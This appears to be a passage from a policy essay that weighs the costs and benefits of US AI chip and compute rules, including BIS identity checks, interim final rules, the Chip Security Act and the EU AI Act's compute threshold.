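Suppose a compute rule costs $2 billion a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the disaster by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.8%. That equals preventing one such disaster every 500 years on average.

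The table varies the size of the loss. Its last row uses BIS's highest cost estimate for the identity checks, $171.7 million a year, and a loss of $10 billion, roughly what the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost worldwide, according to a former White House official.

| Yearly cost | Loss | Reduction needed, in percentage points | Equivalent to preventing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $100 billion | 2 | Every 50 years |
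| $2 billion | $1 trillion | 0.2 | Every 500 years |
| $2 billion | $10 trillion | 0.02 | Every 5,000 years |
| $171.7 million | $10 billion | 1.7 | Every 58 years |

The identity checks themselves would have to prevent one attack on the scale of NotPetya every 58 years. That sounds modest, but an attacker could avoid the checks by using a false passport or a server outside the United States.

The answer also depends on how likely the disaster is without the rule. If the yearly probability is 0.1%, a $2 billion rule cannot save $2 billion a year even if it eliminates the risk. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, because no AI disaster on this scale has happened. People who put the yearly risk at 5% and people who put it at 0.01% will therefore disagree about the rule even if they agree on its costs.

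The rule's benefits could also shrink over time, which is a strong practical reason to review it regularly. Suppose the rule lowers the probability by 0.4 points in its first year, and that this effect then halves every year as training gets cheaper. Its benefits are worth $4 billion in the first year, equal its costs in the second and fall below them after that. Over five years, the rule costs $10 billion and brings benefits worth $7.75 billion. If the government reviewed the rule after two years and ended it, the rule would cost $4 billion and bring benefits worth $6 billion.

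### What the calculation leaves out

The effect of a $2 billion total cost depends on who pays it. Five hyperscalers could split the bill and hardly notice, but if 2,000 small providers paid $1 million each, many would close, and their customers would pay higher prices for years. The costs may also fall on people who don't benefit. Under BIS's November rule, Malaysian cloud companies bear part of the cost of protecting American security. Official American guidance on cost-benefit analysis focuses on effects on people in the United States, so even a careful study by BIS might treat these companies' losses as a side issue.

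Privacy is hard to express as a yearly cost because stolen data can't be recovered, even after a rule ends and companies can stop paying their compliance staff. BIS's estimate for the identity checks covered the work of checking customers but not the value of their privacy. In its high case, the work cost about $93 per new account. If each customer would have paid $93 to keep their details out of the provider's files, counting privacy would have doubled that cost.

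Misuse by a later government is harder to estimate and could be far worse. In the hypothetical example, suppose the government's new powers raise the yearly probability of a $1 trillion abuse by 0.05 percentage points. That adds $500 million a year to the expected cost, so to break even the rule has to lower the risk of an AI disaster by 0.25 points instead of 0.2. If the rule raises the probability of abuse by as much as it lowers the probability of disaster, it does more harm than good.

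The history of the identity checks shows how easily presidents can use an existing power for a new purpose. President Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks in April 2015. President Trump relied on it for his 2021 order on hackers, and according to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), President Biden relied on it for his AI order. None of these uses was sinister, but officials in 2015 could hardly have expected the emergency to support an order on AI.

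Governments have reused personal records in more harmful ways. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of the US census for the rest of the war. The following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living in Washington. When the government collected their answers, it had sincerely promised to keep them secret.

A law can make such changes harder by requiring officials to delete records, setting an end date for a power, or forbidding a use outright. *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, a fact sheet defending the bill, states that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only avoids requiring them. If supporters mean what the fact sheet says, they would lose nothing by adding an actual prohibition.

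### How governments decide in practice

A US federal agency normally publishes a proposed regulation, invites comments, and responds to them in the final version. Under Executive Order 12866 (1993), it must also weigh the regulation's costs against its benefits and send its more important rules to a White House office for review.

Export rules are exempt from the first of these duties. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 frees BIS from the usual requirements to take comments in advance and wait before a rule takes effect. It also bars the ordinary kind of lawsuit challenging a regulation, though other kinds remain possible.

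Export controls on AI chips are not generally exempt from cost-benefit analysis. The 1993 order that requires the analysis excludes military and foreign affairs rules, but it still covers rules on exporting non-defence goods, which under American law include commercial AI chips. The requirement is weak because nobody can enforce the order in court. A separate law requires agencies to study a rule's effect on small businesses, but generally only when they have to publish a proposal first. BIS can issue a chip rule without publishing a proposal, and so without the study that would show whether the rule harms small firms most.

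The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used this freedom repeatedly. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and the January 2025 rule on chip factories were both "interim final rules", which can take effect before BIS considers any comments. According to the summary *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), the December 2024 rules applied immediately, although companies had until the end of the month to comply with some.

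BIS has a good reason to act quickly, because if it announced a chip ban six months early, the companies it wanted to stop would spend those months buying chips. But acting without notice makes officials less likely to hear about mistakes in time. BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, and abandoned it four months later after companies and allied governments had objected. An agency could reduce the risk by consulting a few affected companies in confidence, though that would favour the firms it already knows, which tend to be large.

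The November 2026 rule followed the same pattern. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, directed the work and wrote the rule. The announcement explains the rule's purpose but doesn't estimate its costs or benefits. Morrison Foerster describes a concession to companies caught by surprise, which gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive.

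For companies that want the Bureau of Industry and Security to count their losses, the best evidence is often a list of lost customers or cancelled orders, which they would not want rivals to see. The bureau accepts confidential comments, but a company must justify the secrecy and also supply a version for publication. A hyperscaler's lawyers can do that easily, but a small Malaysian provider may decide not to comment at all, in which case the official record will understate the cost to firms like it.

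The annual defence bill now includes the Chip Security Act, and Rehman observes that this bill nearly always passes. Members of Congress will vote on the whole package, including funding for the armed forces, so few are likely to oppose it over the cost of location checks to cloud companies.

The EU also adopted its compute threshold without a full official estimate of the costs. The European Commission published an assessment of costs and benefits with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, but that draft had no special rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP during negotiations in 2023, so the assessment did not cover its costs.
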